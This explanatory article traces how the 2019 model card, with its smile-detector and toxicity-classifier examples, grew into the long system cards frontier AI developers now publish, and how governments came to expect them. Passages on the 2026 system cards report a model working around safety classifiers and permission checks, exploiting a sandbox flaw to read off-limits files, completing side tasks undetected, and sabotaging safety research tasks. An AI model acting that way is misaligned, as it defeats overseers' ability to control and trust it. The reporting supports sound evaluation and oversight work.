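# Model cards and system cards as the expected form of AI disclosure

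## The 2019 model card and what it asked developers to report

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with a trained AI model to describe the model's uses, test results and limits. Nine researchers, most of them at Google, proposed the format in a paper they presented in January 2019, and they intended it to run one or two pages. The leading AI companies later expanded it into the system card, a much longer document that also covers the model's safeguards and the company's own risk testing. Companies usually publish it when they release the model. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a frontier model, which they may include in a model card or system card. Under the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories give the EU's AI Office a comparable document called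 a Model Report.

Several terms recur in all of these documents. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a model behave harmfully. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. These companies publish safety frameworks, which are policies on the risks they test for and what they do at each level of risk. Much of that testing consists of dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a model could help someone cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Little of this was being considered in 2019. "Model Cards for Model Reporting", the paper that proposed model cards that year, illustrated the idea with two narrow models, one that detected smiles in photographs and one that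 scored online comments for rudeness.

### The problem in 2018

By 2018 a firm could put a model that someone else had trained into a hiring tool, a clinic or a police database without knowing how it performed on the people it would affect. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (first published online in 2018), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues attributed much of this problem to missing documentation. No standard procedure existed for reporting how a trained model performs, and any documentation that came with a model gave users little information about its performance, intended uses or likely failures. Systematic errors in face detection, criminal-justice scoring and comment filtering were discovered only after deployment, when the people affected reported them.

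Commercial face recognition systems failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab. In *Gender Shades* (2018), she and Timnit Gebru, who also worked on the model card proposal, tested three commercial products that classify a person's gender from a photograph. The products misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Standard test datasets could hide such a gap. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one well-known face dataset and 86.2% of another, so a vendor could score well on either and learn almost nothing about how its product performed on darker-skinned people.

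Mitchell and colleagues wanted each model to come with a short record of how it performs for different groups of people. Other industries had already made similar changes. Crash testers began using dummies with typical female characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration began requiring drug trial results to be broken down by age, race and gender.

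### The nine sections of the template

Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards for machine learning engineers, software developers who build on a model's output, organisations deciding whether to adopt it, policymakers, and people affected by its decisions, who might use a card to seek a remedy. They matched items to readers one by one only in the first section. In the other sections, the match depends on what each reader has to decide.

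The first section, Model Details, states who built the model and when, which version and type it is, how the developer trained it, what licence it has, and where to send questions. Most of these items are useful to all readers. The developer's name helps them judge conflicts of interest, and the version number lets them match a known bug to the right release. The model type is useful mainly to engineers, who can infer built-in assumptions from it.

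Intended Use, the second section, most directly addresses the problem of reuse. In it, the developer names the primary uses, the primary users and the uses that are out of scope. Warning labels on food and toys inspired the out-of-scope list, and one sample warning reads "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or piece of a word). A software developer or purchasing manager could stop reading there if the planned use was listed as out of scope.

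Under Factors, the third heading, the developer lists whatever might make performance vary: groups of people, the instruments that capture the input, and the environment. The developer gives one list of relevant factors and another of the factors it evaluated. In the smile detector's card, the first list has gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity. The second has only gender and age, because the public dataset of celebrity photographs used for the model had no labels for the rest. The difference between the two lists is probably the most useful information on the card for a policymaker or for someone the model may misjudge.

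The fourth section, Metrics, is for technical readers. It covers which performance measures the developer chose and why, any decision threshold (the score above which the model answers "yes"), and how uncertain the figures are. The fifth section, Evaluation Data, lists the test datasets, why the developer chose them and any preprocessing. Mitchell and colleagues wanted at least some of these datasets to be public so that third parties could use them, and they wanted hard cases as well as typical ones. For example, a developer whose model will serve a workplace with a uniform staff might also test it on children, elderly people and others from outside that workplace.

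The sixth section, Training Data, should ideally give the same details as the fifth. But according to the template, this "may not be possible to provide in practice", since the data may be proprietary or under a non-disclosure agreement. In that case, developers should give a basic account of how the groups are distributed in the data, so that readers can guess at the biases a model may have picked up.

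The seventh section, Quantitative Analyses, gives results for each factor alone and then for factors in combination, with error bars. Buyers comparing models need these results, and so do regulators and affected people. In the eighth, Ethical Considerations, the developer answers questions about sensitive data, effects on health or safety, steps to reduce risk, and who might be harmed and how. If the developer cannot determine the risks, the card should record that the developer considered them and that they remain unknown. The last section, Caveats and Recommendations, covers remaining issues for the next user or researcher, such as groups absent from the test data or further tests needed in light of the results.

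### Breaking the average apart

The seventh section depends on disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting a model's performance separately for each group or condition instead of as one average. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) uses a simple example to show why this matters. If a test set has 90 examples from group A and 10 from group B, a model that gets every A example right and every B example wrong is 90% accurate overall but useless to group B.

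Mitchell and colleagues also asked for intersectional results, meaning results for combinations such as age and gender together, because splitting by one characteristic at a time may not be enough. They took the idea from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw and retold her example of Emma DeGraffenreid, who took part in a 1976 lawsuit accusing General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges ruled against the plaintiffs because the company hired many women and many Black people, but the women were white secretaries and the Black employees were men in the factories.

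The error rates of the gender classifiers show the same thing. According to Gendered Innovations, a Stanford project, the products misclassified 35% of darker-skinned women, 12% of darker-skinned men, 7% of lighter-skinned women and below 1% of lighter-skinned men. If the four groups were equal in size, the error rate would be about 14% overall, 21% for women and just under 24% for darker-skinned people, so the 35% appears only when the results are split by both gender and skin tone.

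Splitting the test data into finer groups leaves fewer examples in each, so the figures get noisier, which is why Mitchell and colleagues stressed confidence intervals. Someone also has to decide who belongs in which group. For race and gender, the researchers recommended labels people had chosen for themselves, or else labels clearly marked as an observer's perception.

### Four error rates

For a model that answers yes or no, the proposal uses four error rates, all calculated from the numbers of true positives (TP), false positives (FP), true negatives (TN) and false negatives (FN). For the smile detector, "positive" means "smiling".

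| Error rate | Formula | For the smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of non-smiling faces that the model labels "smiling" |
| False negative rate | FN / (FN + TP) | Share of smiling faces that the model misses |
| False discovery rate | FP / (FP + TP) | Share of "smiling" labels that are wrong |
| False omission rate | FN / (FN + TN) | Share of "not smiling" labels that are wrong |

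The false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that the model labels positive, and the false negative rate is the share of truly positive cases that it labels negative. The false discovery and false omission rates measure how often the model's positive and negative answers are wrong, which tells users how far to trust those answers. Which rate matters depends on a person's relationship to the system. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" gives the example of surveillance, where the people running the system want few false negatives and the people being watched want few false positives. Some of the rates also correspond to formal definitions of fairness. Equal false negative rates across groups meet the definition of equality of opportunity, and if false positive rates are equal too, the model meets the definition of equality of odds.

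Two groups can have the same false positive and false negative rates but different false discovery rates, meaning the share of positive labels that are wrong. Suppose a smile detector has false positive and false negative rates of 10% for each of two groups of 1,000 photographs. In the first group, 500 people are smiling. The model finds 450 of them and wrongly labels 50 others as smiling, so its false discovery rate is 50/500, or 10%. In the second group, only 200 are smiling. The model finds 180 of them and wrongly labels 80 others, so its false discovery rate is 80/260, or about 31%. A model card that gave only the false positive and false negative rates would not show this difference.

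The smile detector's card reported four error rates, all between 0.04 and 0.14 at a threshold of 0.5. Broken down by group, the false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for others, and men as a whole had a higher false negative rate. The high false discovery rate could mean that the model handles older men's faces badly or that older men smile less often in the photographs, and a reader needs to compare all the rates to tell which. Mitchell and colleagues advised developers to report every rate and explain which they had prioritised. They concluded that the detector might be a poor choice for a diverse audience and that further training on images of older men could help.

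### The toxicity classifier, worked through

The second example is a classifier from Perspective API, a service run by Jigsaw, a unit of Google. It estimates how likely people are to find a comment toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make them leave a discussion. Its card lists the intended uses as supporting human moderators, giving people feedback as they write, and letting readers filter what they see. It lists fully automated moderation and judgments about specific individuals as out of scope.

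Early toxicity classifiers gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) traced the problem in one such model to its training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in 0.5% of comments overall, and the model had learned to associate the word itself with toxicity. Adding 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles reduced the effect without hurting overall performance. The team measured the effect with a test set of 77,000 examples, half of them toxic, which they made by inserting identity terms into friendly and abusive template sentences. The model card uses a version of this test set.

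The toxicity classifier's card uses a metric called pinned AUC. Plain AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1.0 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUC calculated within one group can miss bias, because a model may rank comments that mention gay people correctly against one another while scoring all of them too high. Dixon and colleagues therefore calculated AUC on a sample drawn half from the group and half from the full set of comments. If the model scores the group too high, the group's harmless comments can rank above toxic comments from the full set, which lowers the AUC.

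Mitchell and colleagues charted the results for versions 1 and 5 of the classifier. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) gives numbers for versions 1 and 6. Between those two versions, the score for the term "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.96 and the score for "homosexual" from 0.85 to 0.98, while terms such as "american" and "mexican" already scored 0.98 in version 1. As the card's designers had hoped, splitting the results by term exposed a fault that a single average would have hidden, and showed that later versions had fixed most of it.

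Within months of the conference, Jigsaw researchers reported a weakness in these pinned AUC scores. One of them, Lucy Vasserman, had also co-written the model card proposal. When they deleted half of the harmless test sentences containing "gay" without changing the model, Version 1's score for the term rose from 0.87 to 0.91, so the model looked fairer only because the test set had changed. Pinned AUC is reliable only when every group has the same mix of toxic and harmless examples, which is true of the template set but rarely of real comments.

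A companion paper, *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), split the measure into parts. One part, which isolates the original complaint, is the probability that a harmless sentence with the identity term scores lower than a toxic sentence without it.

| Identity term | Pinned AUC, version 1 | Pinned AUC, version 6 | Harmless with term vs toxic without, version 1 | Harmless with term vs toxic without, version 6 |
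|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| transgender | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| heterosexual | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Version 1 scored 0.43 for "homosexual", meaning that it ranked a harmless sentence containing the word above a toxic sentence about someone else more often than not. That is much worse than a pinned AUC of 0.85 suggests. The fix also looks less complete, since version 6 still put about one in six pairs in the wrong order for "gay". When Borkan and colleagues tested the model on 1.8 million real comments, they found more bias than the templates had shown. Most of the improvement was in short comments, where the team had concentrated its fix. The card notes that its synthetic test covers only a small set of very specific comments, but a reader could not have guessed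 from this how much the results would change.

### What stayed with the developer

The choice of metric can determine what a reader learns, and Mitchell and colleagues left that choice to the developer. They asked for measures that suit the model's structure and intended use, with reasons for choosing them. They also hoped that people would use the cards to compare rival models. The freedom to choose metrics makes this harder, because two developers who both follow the template faithfully may report no figures in common.

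"Model Cards for Model Reporting" also let developers decide how much detail to give. It described its list of sections as neither complete nor exhaustive, with the expectation that developers would tailor it, and said that the Model Details section should not force anyone to reveal proprietary training techniques. A developer could claim to follow the format after writing either two lines or two pages under Training Data.

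"Model Cards for Model Reporting" did not require anyone to check a finished card, and it acknowledged that a card's usefulness and accuracy depended on "the integrity of the creator(s) of the card itself". It doubted that cards could soon be standardised tightly enough to prevent misleading results, deliberate or accidental, and recommended using them alongside third-party audits, adversarial testing (close to what developers now call red-teaming) and better channels for user feedback. A card would accompany a model after a careful review had found that the foreseeable benefits outweighed the risks. The template has no section for that review, and the card was not meant to determine whether a model should be released.

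Barocas and colleagues pointed out that developers know how a system's components fit together and can test it before release, whereas outsiders usually see only inputs and outputs and often have less money. Outsiders are more credible, though, particularly when the findings are damning. Most of the well-known disaggregated evaluations had come from outsiders, perhaps because companies seldom published their own, and Barocas and colleagues thought model cards might change this.

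### Other designs on offer

Several groups were working on documentation at the same time, and they disagreed about what to document, who should pick the tests and whether anyone should verify the answers.

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed documenting datasets in the way that datasheets document electronic components. In *FactSheets*, Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM (2018) proposed documenting the finished service, which may combine many models. They argued that safe components can add up to an unsafe system. Frontier developers later moved toward documenting whole systems when they expanded the model card into the system card.

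IBM's researchers were also the strictest about metrics. They wanted standard metrics and test conditions, precise enough for customers to reproduce the results, because a supplier choosing its own might pick whatever flattered the service. A supplier could add test results to a FactSheet but never remove any, and every change to the service would require a new version of the FactSheet. The researchers proposed that FactSheets begin as a voluntary practice and expected market pressure to spread them. Third-party certification would perhaps follow for the highest-stakes uses, but they thought requiring outside checks too early might stifle a young industry. Gebru and colleagues did not intend datasheets to serve as verification.

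The two teams also disagreed about automation. Arnold and colleagues expected software to fill in most of a FactSheet while developers built the service. Gebru and colleagues thought this would defeat the purpose, because they wanted people to read the questions before collecting any data, answer them by hand and change their plans if the answers were uncomfortable.

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and civil society groups, tried to develop a common practice from all this. Its ABOUT ML project followed a series of meetings among four researchers, including Mitchell and Gebru, according to the Partnership's *ABOUT ML Origin Story*. AIhub's *The Partnership on AI launches initiative to enhance machine learning transparency* (2019) reported its launch that May. The project's guidance, in the Partnership's *3.4.2 Suggested Documentation Sections for Models*,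 treats documentation as a process of reflection, with the document as a by-product. Consumers might get a non-technical page, while policymakers and advocacy groups would need something they could audit. The guidance also warns that a company can hide key information by disclosing a lot of less important material.

The model card spread furthest among people who share models openly. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) notes that Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models, adopted the card, and counts more than 2,000 citations each for model cards and datasheets. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed some 32,000 model cards.

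## How frontier developers turned the model card into the system card

OpenAI adopted the model card early, publishing one with its language model GPT-2 in 2019 and another with GPT-3 in 2020. It based both on the template that Mitchell and colleagues had proposed. GPT-2's card named AI researchers and practitioners as the main intended users and listed out-of-scope uses, including any that required the generated text to be true. By 2023 OpenAI was publishing a much longer document, the system card, which dealt mostly with risks, safety tests and safeguards.

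### Where the term came from

The name "system card" appears to come from Meta. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Procope, Cheema and colleagues, February 2022) proposed it for products that combine several models. A system that ranks posts may pass data through ordinary software, human reviewers and many models, some of which use other models' outputs as inputs. Separate model cards for the components would not explain how they fit together. IBM researchers had a similar concern when they designed FactSheets. Meta's public announcement, *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), added that a model's effects depend on where a company uses it. An image classifier might help to flag harmful posts in one product and to recommend posts in another.

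Meta's first system card explained how Instagram ranks new posts from the accounts a person follows. In the paper's design, a card opens with a diagram of the system, and readers can click through to the model card of each model inside it. They can also follow an example input through the system step by step, and in some cards change the input to see how the response changes. Meta wanted the cards to be understandable to ordinary users as well as experts. It later released 22 of them, including 14 for Facebook, and still maintains them. It updated the *Instagram Feed AI system* card in June 2026.

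By April 2022, OpenAI was also using the name "system card", but for a different kind of document, which came with DALL·E 2, a model that generates images from text. The file was called "system-card", but *Incident 179*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, gives the title as "DALL·E 2 Preview - Risks and Limitations". The risks included disinformation, explicit images, and gender and racial bias. An article archived in the same database reports that OpenAI had invited 23 outside researchers to red-team the model that February, before its release. OpenAI also found that filtering explicit content out of the training images led the model to produce fewer images of women in general.

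OpenAI acknowledged in the same footnote to its *GPTV System Card* (2023), for the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and its *DALL·E 3 System Card* that the document "takes inspiration from the concepts of model cards and system cards". *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalising the system card. But Meta's cards explain to users how a product works, while OpenAI's describe what could go wrong with a new model and what the company has done about it.

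### What each card added

The GPT-4 system card of March 2023 set the pattern for language models. OpenAI appended it to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), where it fills 60 of the 98 pages, according to *GPT-4*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. The card's first part covers safety challenges. Some come from the model's weaknesses, such as producing convincing text that is subtly false, and others from its strengths, such as a greater ability to give illicit advice. The second part covers OpenAI's preparations: measurements, changes to the model, monitoring, usage policies and work with outside experts. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards are limited and "remain brittle in some cases".

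The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, was one of the outside experts and had early access to test GPT-4 for power-seeking behaviour. The evaluation was new because an outside group was testing for dangerous capabilities, and because it covered what the model might do on its own initiative as well as what users might do with it. The 2019 template had no place for a model's own conduct, since a model such as a smile detector only labels faces.

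OpenAI's next cards covered safeguards and pre-release testing more broadly. For GPT-4V, the company reported findings from expert red-teamers and from an early trial with Be My Eyes, an organisation that builds tools for blind and low-vision people. For DALL·E 3, it described several layers of protection: safeguards in the image model itself, ChatGPT's refusal to write image prompts on some subjects, and classifiers (separate programs that screen text or images) that checked the prompts.

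By February 2025, when OpenAI published the *GPT-4.5 System Card*, the order of topics had become routine. The card covered tests for harmful answers, then resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), then hallucinations and bias, followed by outside red-teaming. Performance for different groups of people, the main subject of a 2019 card, was now one of the first four topics. The card's discussion of training data included what OpenAI had filtered out, such as personal information and sexual content involving minors.

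Anthropic called its documents model cards until February 2025, when it released a system card with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It still lists its system cards under the heading "Model cards" on its developer site, and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a LessWrong review of one of them, calls it a "200+ page model card". Google kept the older name. According to Sidhpurwala and colleagues, it publishes model cards for its Gemini and Gemma models and puts other safety material in separate documents for developers. Microsoft publishes Transparency Notes, which Sidhpurwala and colleagues consider equivalent to system cards.

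### Why the format changed

A smile detector does one task, so its developer can list suitable uses and test the model on those. OpenAI's GPT-4 card opens by mentioning browsing, voice assistants and coding tools. No developer could test a general-purpose model in every setting where people might use it, so developers have organised their testing mostly around types of harm that can arise in many uses, such as weapons, hacking, self-harm and deception. This makes it possible to test a general model, but it is less useful to a hospital or bank that wants to know whether the model suits a particular task.

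Much of a model's behaviour now also depends on things outside the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted people and organisations. A card about the weights alone would be the same for both, although their users can do quite different things. Meta's original argument was similar, but it concerned a chain of models rather than one model and its safeguards.

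Competition helps explain why technical detail disappeared. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI withheld the model's size and hardware, the computing power used in training, the construction of the dataset and the training method, citing both the competitive landscape and safety. Outsiders can't easily tell how much each reason mattered, because withholding these details both protects a commercial lead and makes a powerful model harder to copy. OpenAI disclosed less than Mitchell and colleagues had asked for, even from developers with confidential data.

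Safety frameworks are one reason system cards have grown. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic commits to test its models regularly against thresholds for catastrophic risk and to publish the findings. It publishes some in system cards and some in separate risk reports. Its Frontier Compliance Framework sets out how it meets its obligations under California's law and the EU code. For each new model, Anthropic has to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, and it now records the answer in the system card, a role the 2019 model card did not have.

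### Inside a 2026 system card

The Fable 5.1 card, dated 1 September 2026, is just over 210 pages. It has the same seven main parts as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which came out on 9 June. The page counts below are derived from the two cards' tables of contents.

| Part | Pages, June | Pages, September | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy | 42 | 31 | Catastrophic risks from weapons, automated AI research and the model's own behaviour |
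| Cyber | 12 | 14 | Hacking ability and safeguards against misuse |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 18 | 18 | Harmful and benign requests, child safety, mental health, bias |
| Agentic safety | 11 | 13 | Misuse of AI agents and attacks on them |
| Alignment | 119 | 49 | Honesty, rule-breaking and evasion of oversight |
| Model welfare | 34 | 27 | The model's preferences and apparent distress |
| Capabilities | 56 | 40 | Benchmarks in coding, science, office work and other fields |

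A three-page introduction precedes these parts and contains most of what remains of the template's opening sections. About one page covers training. Anthropic describes the data as a proprietary mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, but doesn't name any dataset or give a size. Much of the rest of that page describes the company's web crawler. The wording had hardly changed since June. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the November card, Mowshowitz (2026), who reads most of these documents, also found no meaningful change there. For permitted and prohibited uses, Anthropic refers readers to its separate Usage Policy, which covers its models in general.

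Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. Outside evaluators tested different versions of the model, including some without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Anthropic says the evaluators' findings contributed to its risk judgments and its decision to launch.

The Responsible Scaling Policy part has the clearest link to a decision. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged from automated tests and tests with human participants that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty", and released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. It also judged the model well below its human researchers in AI research,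 and tests by METR, an independent evaluator, were consistent with this. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that the model itself might cause a catastrophe from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

It is often unclear how developers get from test results to these judgments. For the November card, Anthropic had teams work with Mythos 5.2 on a scenario about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, but no report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model fell short of CB-2, but he objected that Anthropic had not said what result would have reached that threshold, and he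 called such close judgments "a function of vibes". He thought Anthropic had made the wrong call on automated AI research.

The cyber section covers Anthropic's decision about what to block. Anthropic used four sets of tests to measure how well Mythos 5.1 finds and exploits software flaws, and both its staff and outsiders tried to get past the safeguards. Fable 5.1 lets any user look for vulnerabilities in source code. But because the model is better at hacking than its predecessors, Anthropic left a wide safety margin elsewhere and accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless requests.

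The part on safeguards and harmlessness covers everyday misuse. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Results improved when Anthropic tested it on claude.ai, where the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives a model) includes safety guidance. This part's seven pages on bias and integrity are the nearest equivalent to the group-by-group results of 2019. Three of them cover the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when answering questions about people. Two more pages, in the capabilities part, report performance across languages.

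Anthropic tested how willing agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) were to help with malicious coding and how well they resisted prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. It also tested whether the model could run an online influence campaign. A version without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared too easy to distinguish between strong models and the people being persuaded were simulated.

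Alignment takes up the most space. Anthropic drew on logs of its staff using the model, a review of training data, automated audits, honesty tests and analysis of the model's internal workings. In the logs, it found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. An outside partner saw the model use a flaw in its sandbox, the isolated test environment, to read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic also found the model unusually good at completing side tasks undetected, which it treated as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor. One subsection contains Claude's review of the assessment.

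The welfare part records the model's choices between tasks, signs of distress during training and use, and interviews with the model about its circumstances. Anthropic's summary of these results mentions no threshold or launch decision. Outsiders have sometimes taken part in this work. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview included findings from Eleos AI Research.

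The capabilities section mainly helps people choose a model. It reports, for example, that Fable 5.1 matches or beats Fable 5 on coding tasks at roughly half the cost. The figures for competitors' models come mostly from their developers' publications or public leaderboards.

The 2019 template had nine sections, one of which covered harms and safeguards. Five of the seven parts of the Fable 5.1 card deal with them, and those five parts total 125 pages.

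System cards also need revising more often than cards about fixed models because, as Procope and colleagues foresaw, companies keep changing the parts of their systems. Two days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic rewrote the card's description of a safeguard against using the model for frontier AI development to reflect a change in how the safeguard worked. On 25 June it corrected the executive summary, which had given the alignment risk as "low" when the body of the card said "very low".

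### How other companies' documents compare

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days after the Fable 5.1 card, covers many of the same subjects in a different order. Model data and training again take about a page. The next 13 pages cover harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injection, health and hallucinations. Alignment and monitorability (how well people can detect misbehaviour from a model's written reasoning) fill pages 20 to 70, about as much space as Anthropic's alignment part. The UK government's AI Security Institute contributed tests on both subjects, and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, contributed tests on alignment. The section on preparedness, OpenAI's name for its work on severe risks, begins only on page 71.

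OpenAI rearranged this within three months. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November as a website and a PDF, puts the preparedness assessment near the front, ahead of the safeguards. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), the assessment rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities, but only Astra as High for AI self-improvement. Between the two releases, OpenAI had documented another model in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which uses much the same headings as the main card.

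Other developers have adopted the practice, though they agree less on what to call the documents or what to include in them. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a site that summarises developers' documentation, covers 28 models from nine developers, including two models from Google, three from Meta and one from xAI. It also covers models from Mistral, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, so the practice is no longer confined to American companies. Meta has system cards for ranking on Facebook and Instagram, and Free Systems also lists cards for Meta's Muse models.

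Sidhpurwala and colleagues argue that the lack of a standard structure will confuse organisations trying to compare products. Even the two most similar documents report prompt injection results under different headings, "Agentic safety" in Anthropic's card and "Robustness" in OpenAI's. The reader must also work out whether the companies ran comparable tests.

### What page counts measure

In July 2026, people comparing the cards put Claude Fable 5's at 319 pages, GPT-5.6's at 77 and Gemini 3's at 26. The Fable 5 figure is consistent with the card's contents list, which ends with an appendix on page 316, and *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a LessWrong review, also gives 319. But page counts are a weak way to rank the companies' openness, because each divides its material differently. Anthropic puts 56 pages of capability results in the same file as its safety tests, while Google spreads its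 safety material over several documents, so a Gemini model card contains only part of Google's disclosure. Anthropic's count is incomplete too, since it publishes some of its reasoning about catastrophic risk in separate risk reports.

A card's length can also change quickly while its outline stays the same. The seven main parts of Anthropic's card shrank from 292 pages in June to 192 in September, and alignment accounted for 70 of the 100 lost pages. Some of the difference may be because later cards rely on assessments in earlier ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, based part of its risk judgment on the model being no more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. But some subjects also lost their own headings. The UK's AI Security Institute appears in four headings in the June contents list and none in the September list,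 though it had its own section again in November.

A long card at least shows that the developer ran many kinds of tests and was willing to describe them. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, compared the June card with documents from OpenAI and Google. It found that Anthropic gave more information about competing models and about contamination, the leaking of test questions into training data.

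The extra pages also make it harder to find what matters. The LessWrong review of the June card skipped some parts because the card was so long. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also skipped a good deal of OpenAI's November card. He thought much of the material had to be there "in case something goes wrong" but was just what a reader would expect. Simula's researchers found a more serious example in the Fable 5 card. In tests by the UK institute, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic reported the result, but Simula's researchers thought it did so quietly, beneath a reassuring headline.

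## How publishing a card at release came to be expected

OpenAI published its GPT-4 system card in March 2023, four months before the White House asked companies for anything similar. Over the following year or so, several governments wrote the practice into voluntary pledges and guidance, but companies faced no penalty for ignoring them. By 2025, when a leading developer released a model without a card, journalists, researchers and eventually British lawmakers complained, and the company usually explained why.

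### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. The text, which OpenAI reprinted in *Moving AI governance forward*, commits them to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports were to cover safety evaluations, serious limitations, societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Companies could hold back results on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

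The July pledge to publish reports applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company that caught up with GPT-4 owed no report. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed a different version in September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which compared a new model with the company's own most advanced one instead of the industry frontier. Apple joined in July 2024. Neither version set a deadline for the report or explained how to decide which of two models is more powerful "overall". Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the White House also created no way to monitor compliance.

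On 27 October 2023, days before it hosted an international summit on AI safety, the UK government published a paper on the practices it had found at AI companies and in research. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) recommended "publishing a transparency report (such as a model card)" at the point of deployment, and noted that such reports had already accompanied several major releases. It went into more detail than the White House had, suggesting that a report could give the time spent on evaluations, the evaluators' independence and level of access, and the model's capabilities before and after safeguards. It also advised companies to leave out commercially sensitive information, such as detailed accounts of training data. All of these practices were optional, and there was no agreement for companies to sign.

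The same month, the G7 governments published the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which called for transparency reports "for all new significant releases of advanced AI systems", not only for models more capable than the existing frontier. Which companies accepted the code is less clear. In the Fortune article *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) counted Google among the companies that had committed to it, but Wang and colleagues noted that companies had not signed on to it in the way they had signed some national pledges.

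In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, began collecting reports from organisations on how they follow the G7 code. Nineteen organisations filed in the first batch, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*. They included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Meta or xAI. The questions are about an organisation's general practices. For example, one in OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* begins "Describe how your organization conducts testing". A company can answer that once a year without mentioning a particular model, so the scheme does little to make companies publish a card at each release. The OECD launched a second version in May 2026, and more than 50 organisations pledged to use it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, but not Google, Anthropic, Meta or xAI (OECD,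 2026).

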